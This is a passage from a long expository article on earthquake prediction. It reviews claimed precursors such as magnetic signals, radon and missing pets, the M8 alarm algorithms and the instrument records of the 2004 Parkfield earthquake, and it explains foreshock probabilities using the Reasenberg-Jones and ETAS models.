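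Earlier analyses had concentrated on September and October 1989. Thomas, Love and Johnston (2009), in *On the reported magnetic precursor of the 1989 Loma Prieta earthquake*, examined 21 months of data and the sensor's logbook. They found that the background level had shifted repeatedly, long before and long after the earthquake. Noise at all frequencies reached its highest level of the period in July 1990, nine months after the earthquake, and dropped when an amplifier was replaced on 10 July. A jump like the one just before the earthquake occurred around 25 March 1990. The narrow-band signal of September 1989 had switched between two neighbouring frequency bands on a nearly exact 12-hour schedule, which suggested an artificial source.

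Thomas and colleagues also compared the Corralitos record with those from magnetic observatories in Fresno, about 200 kilometres from the epicentre, and Kakioka, Japan, more than 8,000 kilometres away. Disturbances from the upper atmosphere affect the whole planet, so all three records should rise and fall together. In the noisy days before the earthquake, the Corralitos record still largely followed the other two, but at a much higher level. A faulty amplifier would produce this pattern by enlarging existing variations, whereas a new source inside the fault would have added its own.

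This comparison does not rule out the idea that stressed rock had strengthened natural noise, because that would also enlarge existing variations. Similar shifts occurred at other times, however, and the noise dropped after the repair, which is evidence against that idea. The sensor's built-in test signal showed no significant change during the anomalies before the earthquake. But it also stayed normal in July 1990, just before the amplifier was due for replacement, so it could not detect this kind of fault.

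Thomas and colleagues inferred the malfunction from these patterns. The system had not saved the raw voltages, which might have settled the matter. If they are right, the rise three hours before the earthquake was a coincidence, which they argue is much less remarkable given how often the sensor malfunctioned. Anyone who accepts the 1989 anomalies as precursors must also explain why similar anomalies at other times were false alarms.

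Fraser-Smith continued to defend magnetic precursors. He pointed out in Eos (2008) that four separate groups had reported strong magnetic fluctuations before large earthquakes, starting with the 1964 Alaska earthquake, and called for more measurements. Another researcher attributed the Corralitos signal to natural magnetic disturbances. Fraser-Smith, McGill and Bernardi rejected the argument as false in *Comment on "Natural magnetic disturbance fields, not precursors"* (2011).

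His later work shows why a second instrument matters. He had two identical systems running during the Northridge earthquake in southern California in January 1994. He subtracted the more distant system's record from the nearer one's to remove disturbances from the upper atmosphere. He found no signal connected with the earthquake, but the difference between the records still fluctuated throughout the month, sometimes strongly. He noted that Northridge was below magnitude 7, so larger earthquakes might still produce a signal. Other magnetometers in California recorded nothing like the Corralitos signal over the following decade, and the earthquake that those at Parkfield were meant to record had not yet happened.

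### Radon and runaway pets

Radon, a radioactive gas, escapes from rock into groundwater, and new cracks could release more of it. But half of it decays about every 3.8 days, so in groundwater moving a metre a day, only about a thousandth would remain after 38 metres. A change in a well's radon level therefore reflects conditions in the nearby rock, which rainfall can also alter. A distant earthquake could affect the level only if something else first changed the rock around the well. Many publications report high radon near active faults in the weeks before earthquakes, but nobody has demonstrated a strong correlation between the two.

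Animal behaviour is even harder to measure, because people usually remember it after an earthquake. One Californian theory, however, used a written record: lost-pet advertisements in the *San Jose Mercury News*. Its supporters claimed that the number of advertisements rose before an earthquake because dogs and cats sensed magnetic disturbances seven to ten days ahead and ran away. They used the advertisements with two other signs to predict earthquakes of magnitude 3.5 to 5.5 within 70 miles (113 kilometres) of San Jose, and claimed an 80% success rate over 12 years.

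Schaal (1988), in *An Evaluation of the Animal-Behavior Theory For Earthquake Prediction*, counted 41,717 daily reports of missing pets from 1983 to 1985 and compared them with 224 earthquakes of magnitude 2.5 or more. Dogs gave the most useful numbers. Adding up his yearly figures produces the complete table that most precursor claims lack:

| | More missing dogs than average | Fewer than average | Share of weeks with more |
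|---|---|---|---|
| Weeks with an earthquake | 45 | 55 | 45% |
| Weeks without | 24 | 30 | 44% |

Missing dogs were almost equally common in weeks with and without earthquakes. A single year's figures, however, could lead someone to believe the theory. In 1985, an earthquake occurred in 19 of the 24 weeks with many missing dogs (79%), but in only 54% of the other weeks. In 1983 the pattern was reversed, with earthquakes in 48% of the weeks with many missing dogs and 79% of the others.

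The main regular peak Schaal found came each year in the week of the Fourth of July and the week after, perhaps because fireworks frightened the dogs. Most of the earthquakes in his study were small, and newspaper advertisements are a crude measure of behaviour, although the theory's supporters had chosen that measure. The magnitude 6.2 Morgan Hill earthquake of April 1984, centred about 10 miles from San Jose, did not support the theory either. Schaal found normal or below-normal numbers of missing dogs and cats around the time of its many aftershocks.

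### The nominated precursors

In the late 1980s the International Association of Seismology and Physics of the Earth's Interior began a systematic review of precursors, led by Max Wyss, and invited researchers to nominate their best cases. A nomination had to define the anomaly precisely, compare the signal with the noise, show the signal at more than one station, and disclose negative as well as positive results.

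The first round brought 31 nominations. Geller and colleagues report that none met all the criteria, but the reviewers still placed three on a preliminary list of significant precursors. One had no clear definition of an anomaly, another had no count of false alarms or missed earthquakes, and the third came from a single station before a single earthquake. Geller and colleagues considered this strong evidence that useful precursors don't exist, since researchers had presumably submitted their best work.

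By 1997 the review had considered about 40 nominations and accepted five: foreshocks, increased activity months or years before a mainshock, a lull before large aftershocks, a fall in radon in groundwater, and a rise in the water table. Two of the five rested on one observation each. Acceptance meant that a case deserved further study, not that it was ready for use in issuing warnings.

None of the five has become a reliable prediction method. Foreshocks do raise the probability of a larger earthquake, but clustering models such as ETAS already include this effect. A lull before an aftershock cannot give warning of the mainshock, which has already happened. Researchers needed to repeat the radon and groundwater observations at other sites and count how often similar changes occurred without an earthquake following.

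### Alarms from patterns of small earthquakes

Vladimir Keilis-Borok, a Russian geophysicist and mathematician, looked for precursors in earthquake catalogues. Zhuang and Sornette trace this work to the early 1970s, when Keilis-Borok and others began to develop pattern-recognition algorithms. The algorithms issued alarms, called "times of increased probability", that each covered a defined region and period rather than a single date.

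The best known of these algorithms, M8, was designed for very large earthquakes. For magnitude 8 and above, it examines circles with a radius of 667 kilometres. In each, it tracks the number of earthquakes, departures from the long-term trend, how closely the earthquakes cluster, and the number of aftershocks. If almost all these measures become unusually high within three years, M8 issues an alarm for the next five years.

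This was a much better test than most precursors received, because the group fixed the algorithm and circulated its alarms in advance. Vladimir Kossobokov, Keilis-Borok and colleagues reported in 1999 that M8 had predicted all five earthquakes of magnitude 8 or more around the Pacific from 1992 to 1997. The alarms covered 36% of the territory and time, weighted by how common earthquakes were in each place. Random alarms with the same coverage would include all five only 0.6% of the time. For earthquakes of magnitude 7.5 or more, M8 predicted 10 of 19 with alarms covering 40%, a result that random alarms would match about 19% of the time.

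Molchan and Romashkova later analysed the magnitude 8 test up to 2009. They found that estimates of its statistical significance were still unstable because there had been few large earthquakes, but thought the results suggested some real skill. But each alarm covers a circle larger than Peru and lasts five years, so a government might use it to check its emergency plans, but not to evacuate anyone.

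Other pattern methods did worse when tested independently. Jochen Zschau, a German geophysicist, promoted one called Seismolap, which looked for a lull in small earthquakes followed by a cluster around the future epicentre. Geller's opinion piece reports that the German government gave Zschau about $2 million for a year's work, apparently without peer review. When Paul Reasenberg applied the algorithm to California, its output changed with the choice of settings. It generated so many forecasts that some matched large earthquakes, apparently by chance.

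Keilis-Borok's group then tried to shorten its alarms from years to months. Its new method was to find a recent chain of small earthquakes, then search the preceding years for longer-term patterns in the same area. In 2003 the group appeared to have predicted two earthquakes, one of magnitude 8 off Hokkaido, Japan, in September and one of magnitude 6.5 at San Simeon, California, in December. Its next alarm, which became public early in 2004, was for an earthquake of magnitude 6.4 or more by 5 September, within an area of about 32,000 square kilometres in southern California that included part of the Mojave Desert.

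California's evaluation council reviewed the prediction and decided it did not justify special action by the state. The deadline passed without an earthquake of the required size. The magnitude 6 earthquake at Parkfield came 23 days after the deadline, was too small, and was outside the predicted area.

One failed alarm is weak evidence against a method that is expected to succeed only some of the time. Suppose such an earthquake strikes this area once a decade on average, so the chance of one in any eight months is about 6%. If half the alarms from a working method came true, this failure would roughly halve the odds that the group's method worked. A firm verdict would require several more alarms. Because the deadline was public, this one was at least recorded as a false alarm.

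### Failed searches and the physics of rupture

Seismologists had by then argued for years over whether the search for precursors could ever succeed. In 1997 Geller and colleagues made two separate arguments that it could not. Their empirical argument was that researchers had claimed thousands of precursors, generally after the earthquakes, but had found none that worked reliably. The supposed signals varied greatly from one earthquake to the next, often appeared at only one station, and had no objective definition. Each new claim also added new conditions, which made it difficult to test any general hypothesis.

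They also made a physical argument, that the crust is in a state of self-organised criticality, in which it is always close to failure and a small disturbance can set off a cascade of any size. An earthquake begins when a small patch of fault slips, and it grows if the slip spreads. Whether it becomes large would then depend on countless details of stress and rock over a wide volume, which nobody can measure. If b is 1, about one in every 1,000 earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more reaches magnitude 7, and nobody could tell which one from observations at the start.

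They supported this with the Gutenberg-Richter law, which holds from magnitude 0 up to all but the largest earthquakes. If large earthquakes required special conditions, one might expect a break in the curve at the magnitude where they begin. But the law describes a whole population of earthquakes. Many small fault patches and a few large ones, each producing earthquakes of a fixed size, could produce the same curve. In that case, knowing the patch would help to predict the magnitude, as was assumed in the characteristic earthquake model used at Parkfield.

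The physical argument also concerns magnitude more than time. Even if all earthquakes begin alike, a fault might change detectably before an earthquake of any size. That change would be a real precursor, and a warning based on it could give the time correctly. But the warning would be of little use for evacuations, because only about one in 1,000 of the earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more that followed such warnings would reach magnitude 7.

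Geller and colleagues thought it made no practical difference whether earthquake prediction was "inherently impossible" or "fiendishly difficult". They reasoned that each failed attempt makes the next less likely to succeed, and that the obvious ideas had failed for over a century. They preferred to spend money on long-term hazard estimates, which engineers can use to design safer buildings, and on getting information to rescuers quickly.

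False hopes of predicting earthquakes also did harm. Geller's opinion piece describes the case of Iben Browning, a business consultant with a doctorate in biology, who predicted a large earthquake at New Madrid, Missouri, for the first days of December 1990. Schools closed on 3 December, and Browning sold explanatory videotapes for $99 each, but the earthquake did not occur.

In his reply, Wyss argued that scientists should investigate how predictable earthquakes are. He knew the weaknesses of the evidence well, having led the review of nominated precursors, seen his own forecast from seismic quiescence fail at Parkfield, and criticised VAN. He had found that a list of earthquakes the VAN group matched to its signals omitted 37% of those in the official Greek bulletin, including the largest.

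Failed searches are stronger evidence against a useful precursor if they were likely to find one that existed. Suppose the initial probability that such a precursor exists is 50%. If ten independent searches each had a 20% chance of finding it, their failure would reduce that probability to about 10%. If each had only a 2% chance, it would still be about 45%. Geller and colleagues criticized past work for vague hypotheses and poor records, but these flaws also make a search less likely to find a real precursor, so its failure is weaker evidence. Their evidence is strong against large, obvious signals that ordinary instruments would have recorded many times, but weaker against small changes deep on a fault.

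Zhuang and Sornette recount that in the 1999 debate in *Nature*, some contributors thought decades of failure had cast serious doubt on predicting individual earthquakes. Others considered it too early to give up, because observations were limited and nobody fully understood how ruptures begin. Those in between pointed out that earthquakes are neither periodic nor completely random, and wanted to find out how far their clustering and location could improve forecasts. They favoured probabilities over yes-or-no predictions, and prospective tests over collections of past successes.

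## The earthquake of 28 September 2004 and what the instruments recorded

The Parkfield earthquake struck at 10:15 a.m. on 28 September 2004, with a magnitude of 6.0. It injured nobody and did little damage because the area is thinly populated. *Preliminary report on the 28 September 2004, M 6.0 Parkfield, California earthquake* (Langbein, Borcherdt and colleagues, 2005) puts the epicentre 11 kilometres southeast of the town, beside Gold Hill. The fault broke northwest from there to Middle Mountain, through the centre of the instrument network.

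### What matched the forecast

| | Expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | About 6 | 6.0 |
| Fault section | Between Middle Mountain and Gold Hill | The same section |
| Date | 1985 to the end of 1992 | 28 September 2004 |
| Starting point | Under Middle Mountain | Under Gold Hill |
| Direction | Northwest to southeast | Southeast to northwest |
| Foreshock | Perhaps one of about magnitude 5, as in 1934 and 1966 | None above magnitude 0 |

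The California Integrated Seismic Network (CISN), which combines the state's main monitoring agencies, conceded in its *Comparison with the forecast* that the timing "clearly failed". The forecast was right about the magnitude and the fault section, but this is weak evidence in its favor. USGS had chosen this section because it kept producing earthquakes of about magnitude 6, so another one there would be unsurprising under almost any theory. The more specific expectations came from the 1934 and 1966 earthquakes, and the 2004 earthquake met none of them.

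The error in predicting where the earthquake would start mattered most for the warning system. Roeloffs and Langbein wrote in 1994 that the monitoring was designed on the assumption that the next earthquake would begin beneath Middle Mountain. No earthquake elsewhere could trigger level A by itself, so even a magnitude 5 foreshock at Gold Hill would not have produced a public warning.

The reversed direction matters to engineers because a rupture sends its strongest pulses of shaking ahead of it. Some seismologists had hoped to predict the direction from the contrast between the rocks on either side of a fault. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the 2004 Parkfield Earthquake* (Harris and Arrowsmith, 2006) lists Parkfield as a reason to doubt that this works.

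The earthquake was also smaller than the slip-predictable model implies. In that model, an earthquake releases all the slip that has built up since the last one, so a longer interval should produce a larger earthquake. At 33 millimetres a year, the fault would have stored about 1.3 metres of slip in 38 years, but the slip in 2004 peaked at 40 to 50 centimetres. Creep after the earthquake released about as much again without shaking the ground, but Harris and Arrowsmith report that the total still falls short.

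CISN nevertheless maintains that the earthquake "was not late according to current models". In these models, irregularity is the standard deviation of the intervals between earthquakes divided by their average. CISN gives a value of 0.44 for Parkfield, within the usual range of 0.3 to 0.7. With an average interval of about 25 years, the standard deviation is 11 years. The 2004 earthquake fits easily within this spread, but the spread is too wide for USGS to have used such a model to predict the decade of the earthquake.

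### The last weeks, days and seconds

Harris and Arrowsmith report that no sensor recorded a notable precursor. How much this rules out depends on what each instrument could have detected:

| Measurement | Time before the earthquake | Approximate detection limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strain, fast recording | Last 25 seconds at most | 0.01 to 0.15 parts per billion | Nothing |
| Borehole strain | Weeks to seconds | Very fine for seconds, much coarser for days | No coherent acceleration |
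| Water pressure in the rock | Weeks to seconds | 1 mm of water level in the wells | No coherent acceleration |
| Surface movement, including creep | Weeks to minutes | 0.01 mm on a creepmeter | No change |
| Magnetic field, seven sites | A month to minutes | 0.3 nanotesla between sites 10 km apart | Nothing above the noise |
| Magnetic noise, 0.01 to 20 Hz | Days to minutes | 0.014 to 0.063 nanotesla | No increase |
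| Electric field, same band | Days to minutes | 13 to 28 microvolts per km | No signal |

The fast strain recordings come from an array of 11 stations, five of them with strainmeters. Some stations saved only 25 seconds of data from before the shaking, and others only 2.3 seconds. Borcherdt, Johnston and colleagues (2006), in *Recordings of the Parkfield 2004 Earthquake on the GEOS Array*, found no precursor at a resolution of 10⁻¹¹, or one millimetre in 100,000 kilometres. The traces drifted by up to 0.15 parts per billion, however, so a smaller signal could have been present at the noisier stations.

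Johnston, Borcherdt and colleagues (2006), in *Continuous borehole strain and pore pressure in the near field*, calculated that any slip that started the rupture covered a patch less than 30 metres across and released less energy than a magnitude 2.2 earthquake, which has about 1/500,000 of the seismic moment of the earthquake that followed. A few sites showed small changes in strain rate in the 24 hours before the earthquake, but these were not significant and did not have the form expected of a fault beginning to slip. The rock's response to the Earth's tides also did not change. If new cracks had softened a large volume around the fault, as in the dilatancy model, the tides should have deformed the rock more.

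Johnston and colleagues concluded that a rupture which starts so small and grows so quickly "precludes useful prediction of damaging earthquakes". The evidence is very strong for the last few seconds before the earthquake but weaker for the preceding days. If the strainmeters were as noisy as in 1992, they could have missed slow slip with the same moment as that year's magnitude 4.7 earthquake. That moment is about a ninetieth of the mainshock's and more than 5,000 times the limit for the final seconds.

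The same noise could have hidden the lower part of the 5 to 40 parts per billion of strain that Tullis and Stuart had simulated, if that strain had built up steadily. But slip that leads to a rupture should speed up. If its rate rose in inverse proportion to the time remaining, from five days before the earthquake to one second before, about a quarter of the strain would build up in the last 25 seconds. Even if the total were only 5 parts per billion, that quarter would be more than one part per billion, at least eight times the largest wobble on the traces. The null result is therefore good evidence against accelerating slip of the simulated size, provided the stations were as well placed as the simulation assumed. It does not exclude steady slip or slip that stopped before the earthquake.

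In the other simulation, surface creep sped up for one to three years before the earthquake. Normal creep in the last few weeks does not rule this out, because a gradual change might already have been under way when those weeks began. Harris and Arrowsmith's summary makes an obvious acceleration unlikely, but it does not state how large an acceleration could have been missed.

Borcherdt and colleagues thought that sensors would have to be much closer to where the rupture starts to detect anything. The strain from a small patch of slip falls off with roughly the cube of the distance, so moving a sensor from eight kilometres away to one would let it detect slip about 500 times smaller. But placing a sensor that close requires knowing where the rupture will begin, and the forecast for Parkfield, the best-studied section of fault in the world, was wrong about this by some 20 kilometres.

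### A direct test of the magnetic and electric claims

Parkfield also offered a test of the signals reported at Corralitos and in Greece. Johnston, Sasai and colleagues (2006), in *Seismomagnetic Effects from the Long-Awaited 28 September 2004 M 6.0 Parkfield Earthquake*, had seven magnetometers along 60 kilometres of fault, all working despite cuts to their maintenance. They subtracted one site's readings from another's to remove disturbances from the upper atmosphere. What remained still scattered, and more so for sites farther apart. For hourly averages from two sites d kilometres apart, the standard deviation in nanotesla was about:

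σ = 0.07 + 0.01d

The magnetic field shifted by 0.2 to 0.5 nanotesla at five sites when the earthquake struck, about the change expected in magnetised rock from the sudden drop in stress. This shows that the instruments responded to stress on the fault, which strengthens the null result. They would probably have detected a stress change before the earthquake if it had been comparable to the earthquake's own, but not if it had been much smaller.

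A separate station near the northwestern end of the rupture measured the frequencies at which Fraser-Smith had reported a signal at Corralitos before the Loma Prieta earthquake. Data from a second station farther up the fault were used to remove natural disturbances, which Fraser-Smith had been unable to do in 1989. Nothing like the Corralitos signal appeared, although a signal of that size, about 1 nanotesla, would have been 16 to 70 times the noise limits at Parkfield, depending on the direction measured. The electrodes also recorded nothing like the signals the VAN group had reported in Greece. A comparable signal, of 25 millivolts per kilometre, would have been roughly a thousand times the noise limit.

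Fraser-Smith could object that the Parkfield earthquake was smaller than Loma Prieta. Johnston and colleagues answered that a larger earthquake breaks a longer stretch of fault without necessarily releasing more stress at any one point, and that their station was near the end of the rupture, where stress changes most. That answer is less convincing for the period before the earthquake, when the relevant place was the other end, where the rupture began. The VAN group could not make the same objection about size, since it claimed to predict earthquakes of magnitude 5 and above from much farther away. But one station cannot exclude a signal that reaches only certain places.

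Over 25 years, about 150 earthquakes of magnitude 5 or more occurred along the San Andreas within range of at least two USGS magnetometers, but no two magnetometers recorded a precursor to the same earthquake. The only clear anomaly, of 1 nanotesla, preceded a magnitude 5.2 earthquake in 1974. One magnetometer recorded it, and a second showed some hints of it.

### Signals that researchers found afterwards

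Several researchers have since re-examined the records and found changes before the earthquake. The longest-lasting began in 1993, when the laser and strainmeters had suggested faster slip. Johnston and colleagues found that the magnetic field also began to change faster that year, eventually by up to 5 nanotesla. The end of the drought might explain the strain, but rain would not alter the magnetic field in this way. Johnston's group thought faster loading might have helped to bring on the earthquake, though "the details are not at all clear". The change began eleven years before the earthquake, too early to be useful as a warning.

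Deep tremor, a faint, prolonged vibration from the fault below the depths where earthquakes start, is a more interesting candidate. Robert Nadeau and Aurélie Guilhem reported in 2009 that tremor had increased about a month before the earthquake. Malagnini, Nadeau and Parsons (2024), in *Seismic attenuation and stress on the San Andreas Fault at Parkfield*, call this increase a "foretremor" and add that about 120 unusually quiet days preceded it. Nobody could have acted on the pattern at the time, because Nadeau and a colleague published their discovery of the tremor only after the earthquake, and no alert rule covered it. The borehole strainmeters also showed no change during episodes of tremor, so no second instrument confirmed that the fault was moving.

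Malagnini and colleagues also examined how much the rock near the fault weakened passing seismic waves. Cracks and the water in them absorb energy, so changes in absorption might reveal changes in stress. The team used 225,557 recordings of 6,851 small earthquakes from 2001 to 2023. About six weeks before the 2004 earthquake, absorption rose for waves of 2 to 5 hertz and fell for waves of 30 to 50 hertz, on both sides of the fault. They interpreted these opposite changes as cracks joining up shortly before the fault failed.

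This is a detailed observation of one earthquake. The split did not appear in the two frequency bands between these, and the researchers chose what to compare after they knew the earthquake's date. They had little earlier data for comparison, because a lack of money had shut down the borehole seismometers from June 1998 until early 2001. That left less than four years of records before the earthquake, and during that time, in December 2003, the magnitude 6.5 San Simeon earthquake also changed the absorption.

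In 2023, Malagnini and colleagues saw a quiet period and then an increase in tremor, similar to the 2004 pattern. They wondered whether this was another foretremor but admitted that they had no solid proof. No magnitude 6 earthquake followed within two years. An alarm based on the 2004 pattern would therefore have produced one hit, identified only in retrospect, and one false alarm.

Slow slip may also remain hidden in the old records. Hoodline's *Hidden Parkfield Fault Slips Shake Up California Quake Risk Playbook* (2026), a partly AI-written local news report, describes a study that used machine learning to find short slow-slip events in years of borehole strain data. These events seemed to make small, low-frequency earthquakes nearby more frequent. If the finding holds, earlier analyses missed real movements of the fault. A warning would also require a way to tell the slips that precede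 a magnitude 6 earthquake from those that don't.

### Was the experiment a success?

In 2005, Bakun, who had helped to make the forecast, and his colleagues concluded that the absence of obvious precursors showed that reliable short-term prediction was still not possible. They considered the measurements a scientific success, because nobody had previously recorded an earthquake of this size from inside such a dense network. They proposed working instead on predicting where shaking will be strong, which would reduce losses without requiring anyone to predict the date of an earthquake.

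The shaking records support that proposal. Harris and Arrowsmith call the earthquake the best recorded in the world up to then. At one station the ground accelerated at more than twice the acceleration of gravity, among the highest values ever measured, while other stations close by recorded far less. A designer who ignored the extreme end of the expected range would have ruled out shaking that this moderate earthquake produced.

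Jackson and Kagan judged the forecast more harshly. They argued that it was wrong about the earthquake's character as well as its date, and that its wording was too vague to score properly. The vagueness does not change the main verdict, because 2004 lies outside every version of the official window. But if a magnitude 5.4 earthquake had started at Gold Hill in 1991, for example, no one could have determined from the documents whether the forecast had succeeded.

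They also argued that an earthquake fitting the general description was reasonably likely to happen by chance. The probability depends on the assumed rate. If magnitude 6 earthquakes strike Parkfield at random, on average once every 21.9 years, the chance of at least one between the start of 1985 and September 2004 was 59%. At 1% a year, the upper limit Kagan estimated in 1997 from the fault's rate of movement, the chance was 18%. The first rate makes the earthquake unremarkable, but it comes from the same list of past earthquakes that Kagan considered a biased selection. His own lower rate makes another earthquake somewhat surprising, which gives a little support to the idea that Parkfield is special.

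Jackson and Kagan's most important objection concerns the characteristic earthquake model in general. Seismologists had chosen Parkfield for its regular record, so a fair test of the model requires forecasts for many fault sections, fixed in advance. Stuart Nishenko had published such forecasts for fault segments around the Pacific, covering 1989 to 1999. Kagan and Jackson checked them after five years and rejected the hypothesis behind them. In 2006 they wrote that the original model had failed comprehensive tests but was still widely used. Official hazard calculations used modified versions that let neighbouring segments affect one another and allowed for uncertainty in the parameters. Jackson and Kagan objected that every added parameter makes a model harder to prove wrong.

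Harris and Arrowsmith point out that the 2004 rupture stayed within the expected section of the fault, which suggests that something in the fault confines these earthquakes. But the rupture started at the opposite end of that section and came after the longest wait on record. A forecaster could reasonably use Parkfield to say where a magnitude 6 earthquake is likely, but the case for a repeating event with a fixed starting point and schedule is much weaker than it looked in 1985.

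### The next one

*The next M6 Parkfield Earthquake* (Hearn, 2026), a USGS planning summary submitted on 30 August 2026, gives 2004 as the date of the last M6 earthquake at Parkfield. By then, 21.9 years had passed, the same as the average interval used in the original forecast.

A forecast that the next Parkfield mainshock would occur in mid-2024 has already failed. In *Forecasting the next Parkfield mainshock on the San Andreas fault* (2020), Sebastiani and Malagnini used the positions of small earthquakes to calculate the centre of activity along the fault for each day, then tracked how widely it varied over time. In their account, the variation grows while the two sides of the fault lock together and shrinks as the locked area wears away, until the remaining patch breaks. By extending the decline that began in 1988, they obtained what they called "a very accurate retrospective prediction"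 of the 2004 earthquake. They used the same method to forecast the next one.

They sent colleagues regular updates and expected the estimate to become more precise as the date approached, and final early in 2024. More than two years later there had been no earthquake. They had allowed for disturbance from other earthquakes, but Malagnini and colleagues reported in March 2024 that no nearby earthquake had altered the stress on the section during the current cycle. The method therefore got the date wrong in its first real prediction, although it had closely fitted the 2004 earthquake in retrospect.

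Malagnini and colleagues think the present cycle will last close to 22 years because they attribute the 38-year wait mainly to the 1983 Coalinga earthquake, although Harris and Arrowsmith cite calculated delays of a few years at most. The split in absorption had not reappeared by late 2023, and Malagnini told Live Science, "We are waiting" (*Part of the San Andreas fault may be gearing up*, 2024). He and his colleagues suggested that the earthquake was still more than six to eight weeks away or would start in a different place. If the second explanation is allowed, even an earthquake without the split would not be evidence against the signal.

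The dates alone support only a broad forecast. *The occupation of a box as a toy model* gives the average of the six intervals up to 2004 as 24.6 years, with a standard deviation of 9.25 years. Counting from the 2004 earthquake, one standard deviation either side of the average gives a range from about 2020 to 2038. *Updating seismic hazard at Parkfield* estimates yearly probabilities by fitting five recurrence models to the series. A lognormal distribution fitted to the six intervals gives a probability of about 8% for the year from October 2026 and 37% for the next five years. If the earthquakes occur at random at the same average rate, the probabilities are 4% and 18%.

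USGS is preparing for the next Parkfield earthquake with limited money and staff. Hearn's plans include a detailed laser survey of the ground, better seismometers towards the southern end of the fault section, and a new accelerometer at Middle Mountain, near the site of the extreme shaking in 2004. The agency's five priority topics cover how ruptures repeat, spread and stop, how strongly the ground shakes, the shape of the fault at depth, and how slip divides between earthquakes and creep, but not short-term precursors. Academic researchers still want to know how an earthquake begins, and in the *2026 SCEC Parkfield 2.0 Workshop Report*, Ellsworth, Bürgmann and colleagues (2026) propose a modernised observatory at Parkfield partly to study this.

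## Foreshocks and why they are identified only afterwards

Foreshocks are the one precursor that seismologists agree is real. They prompted the last-minute warnings at Haicheng and preceded the Parkfield earthquakes of 1934 and 1966. But seismologists can classify an earthquake as a foreshock only after a larger one follows it nearby. Zhuang and Sornette regard this as a fundamental difficulty in using foreshocks as warnings.

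### Two frequencies that are easy to confuse

*Does Foreshock Identification Depend on Seismic Monitoring Capability?* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites past estimates that 10% to 70% of mainshocks had a smaller earthquake beforehand. Judging the risk after a small earthquake requires a different figure, the share of small earthquakes that precede a larger one. Lucile Jones, who later helped to revise the Parkfield alert probabilities, calculated this share for southern California in 1985. About 6% of earthquakes of magnitude 3 or more preceded a larger one within five days and 10 kilometres. Most of those larger earthquakes were still small, and the chance that a magnitude 3 would precede a magnitude 5 or more was below 1%.

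The share of mainshocks that have foreshocks can be high while the share of small earthquakes that are foreshocks stays low, because small earthquakes are common. If the b-value is 1, a region that has ten earthquakes of magnitude 5 or more will have about 1,000 of magnitude 3 or more. Suppose five of the ten each had a single foreshock of at least magnitude 3. Half of the mainshocks then had foreshocks, but only five of the 1,000 earthquakes, or 0.5%, were foreshocks. Even if all ten mainshocks had one foreshock each, that share would only reach 1%.

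Better instruments do not solve this problem. Suppose a denser network records about 10,000 earthquakes, down to magnitude 2, including foreshocks before eight of the ten mainshocks instead of five. The share of earthquakes that are foreshocks then drops from 0.5% to 0.08%. Foreshocks often come in groups, which would raise these percentages somewhat, but each group gives people only one occasion to act.

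Shearer and Chen (2015), in *Analysis of Foreshock Sequences in California and Implications for Earthquake Triggering*, found that the properties of foreshocks do not reliably predict the magnitude of the mainshock. A warning would be more useful if they did, or if foreshocks looked different from other earthquakes.

### The Reasenberg-Jones calculation

In 1989 Paul Reasenberg and Jones, both of USGS, published a formula for the chance of further earthquakes after one has struck. It multiplies the Gutenberg-Richter law by the modified Omori law. After an earthquake of magnitude Mₘ, the daily rate of earthquakes of magnitude M or more at time t is:

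λ(t, M) = 10^(a + b(Mₘ − M)) × (t + c)^(−p)

Here a sets how productive the sequence is, b is the b-value, and c and p control how quickly activity dies away. The generic values for California are a = −1.67, b = 0.91, c = 0.05 days and p = 1.08. Reasenberg and Jones developed the formula mainly for aftershocks, but when M is larger than Mₘ, the formula gives the chance that the first earthquake was a foreshock.

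For a magnitude 6 or more after a magnitude 5, the magnitude term is:

10^(−1.67 + 0.91 × (5 − 6)) = 10^(−2.58) = 0.0026

Adding up the time term over the first three days gives:

(0.05^(−0.08) − 3.05^(−0.08)) / 0.08 = 4.45

The expected number of such earthquakes is therefore 0.0026 × 4.45, or about 0.012, and the chance of at least one is 1.2%. The same calculation for other magnitudes gives:

| Magnitude of the later earthquake | Chance within three days of a magnitude 5 |
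|---|---|
| 4 or more | 54% |
| 5 or more | 9% |
| 6 or more | 1.2% |
| 7 or more | 0.14% |

In a region that has a magnitude 6 earthquake every 20 years, the chance of one in any three-day period is normally about 0.04%. A magnitude 5 raises that chance almost 30-fold, to about 1.2%, a larger increase than most claimed precursors have shown. But if officials issued an alarm after every magnitude 5, about 85 out of 86 alarms would be false.

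The extra risk also fades quickly. About a sixth of it falls within the first hour and more than three-quarters within the first day. If officials took a day to decide and nothing had happened by then, the chance for the remaining two days would be less than 0.3%.

The formula omits the local assumptions that had raised the Parkfield figure to 37%. Its main weakness is that it attributes the whole sequence to one earthquake, although a large aftershock can start its own sequence.

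### How ETAS produces foreshocks

The ETAS model, which the Japanese statistician Yosihiko Ogata introduced in 1988, removes that restriction by letting every earthquake trigger others. In its simplest form, it gives the rate of earthquakes at time t as:

λ(t) = μ + Σ K × 10^(α(mᵢ − m₀)) × g(t − tᵢ)

The first term, μ, is the background rate, which covers earthquakes that no earlier one triggered. The sum runs over every past earthquake i, with magnitude mᵢ and time tᵢ. The smallest magnitude in the catalogue is m₀. K is the average number of earthquakes that one of this size triggers directly, and α determines how much that number grows with magnitude. The function g spreads these earthquakes over time according to the modified Omori law:

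g(τ) = ((p − 1)/c) × (1 + τ/c)^(−p)

Fuller versions of the model also spread the triggered earthquakes over an area around the earthquake that triggered them, and a larger triggering earthquake has a wider area. The model draws each new earthquake's magnitude from the Gutenberg-Richter law, regardless of what triggered it. A magnitude 3 can therefore trigger a magnitude 6, though it rarely does.

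Prabowo, Lippiello and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Number of Foreshocks Underestimated?*, simulated earthquakes with values fitted to southern California: m₀ = 3, K = 0.038, α = 0.8 and b = 1.06. These imply the following:

| Magnitude | Earthquakes of magnitude 3 or more that it triggers directly, on average | Chance that at least one is as large as itself |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.04 | 3.7% |
| 4 | 0.24 | 2.1% |
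| 5 | 1.5 | 1.1% |
| 6 | 9.5 | 0.6% |

In *Foreshocks Explained by Cascades of Triggered Seismicity*, Agnès Helmstetter and Didier Sornette argued for a model in which a fault does nothing special before a large earthquake. Occasionally an earthquake triggers one larger than itself, and seismologists then call the first a foreshock.

Such cascades can produce foreshocks before many mainshocks. In artificial catalogues that Cui and colleagues generated with ETAS, about half of the mainshocks of magnitude 5 or more had foreshocks. Each small earthquake was very unlikely to trigger a large one, but there were enough small earthquakes to trigger a substantial share of the large ones. A high proportion of mainshocks with foreshocks is therefore not evidence that faults produce warning signals before large earthquakes.

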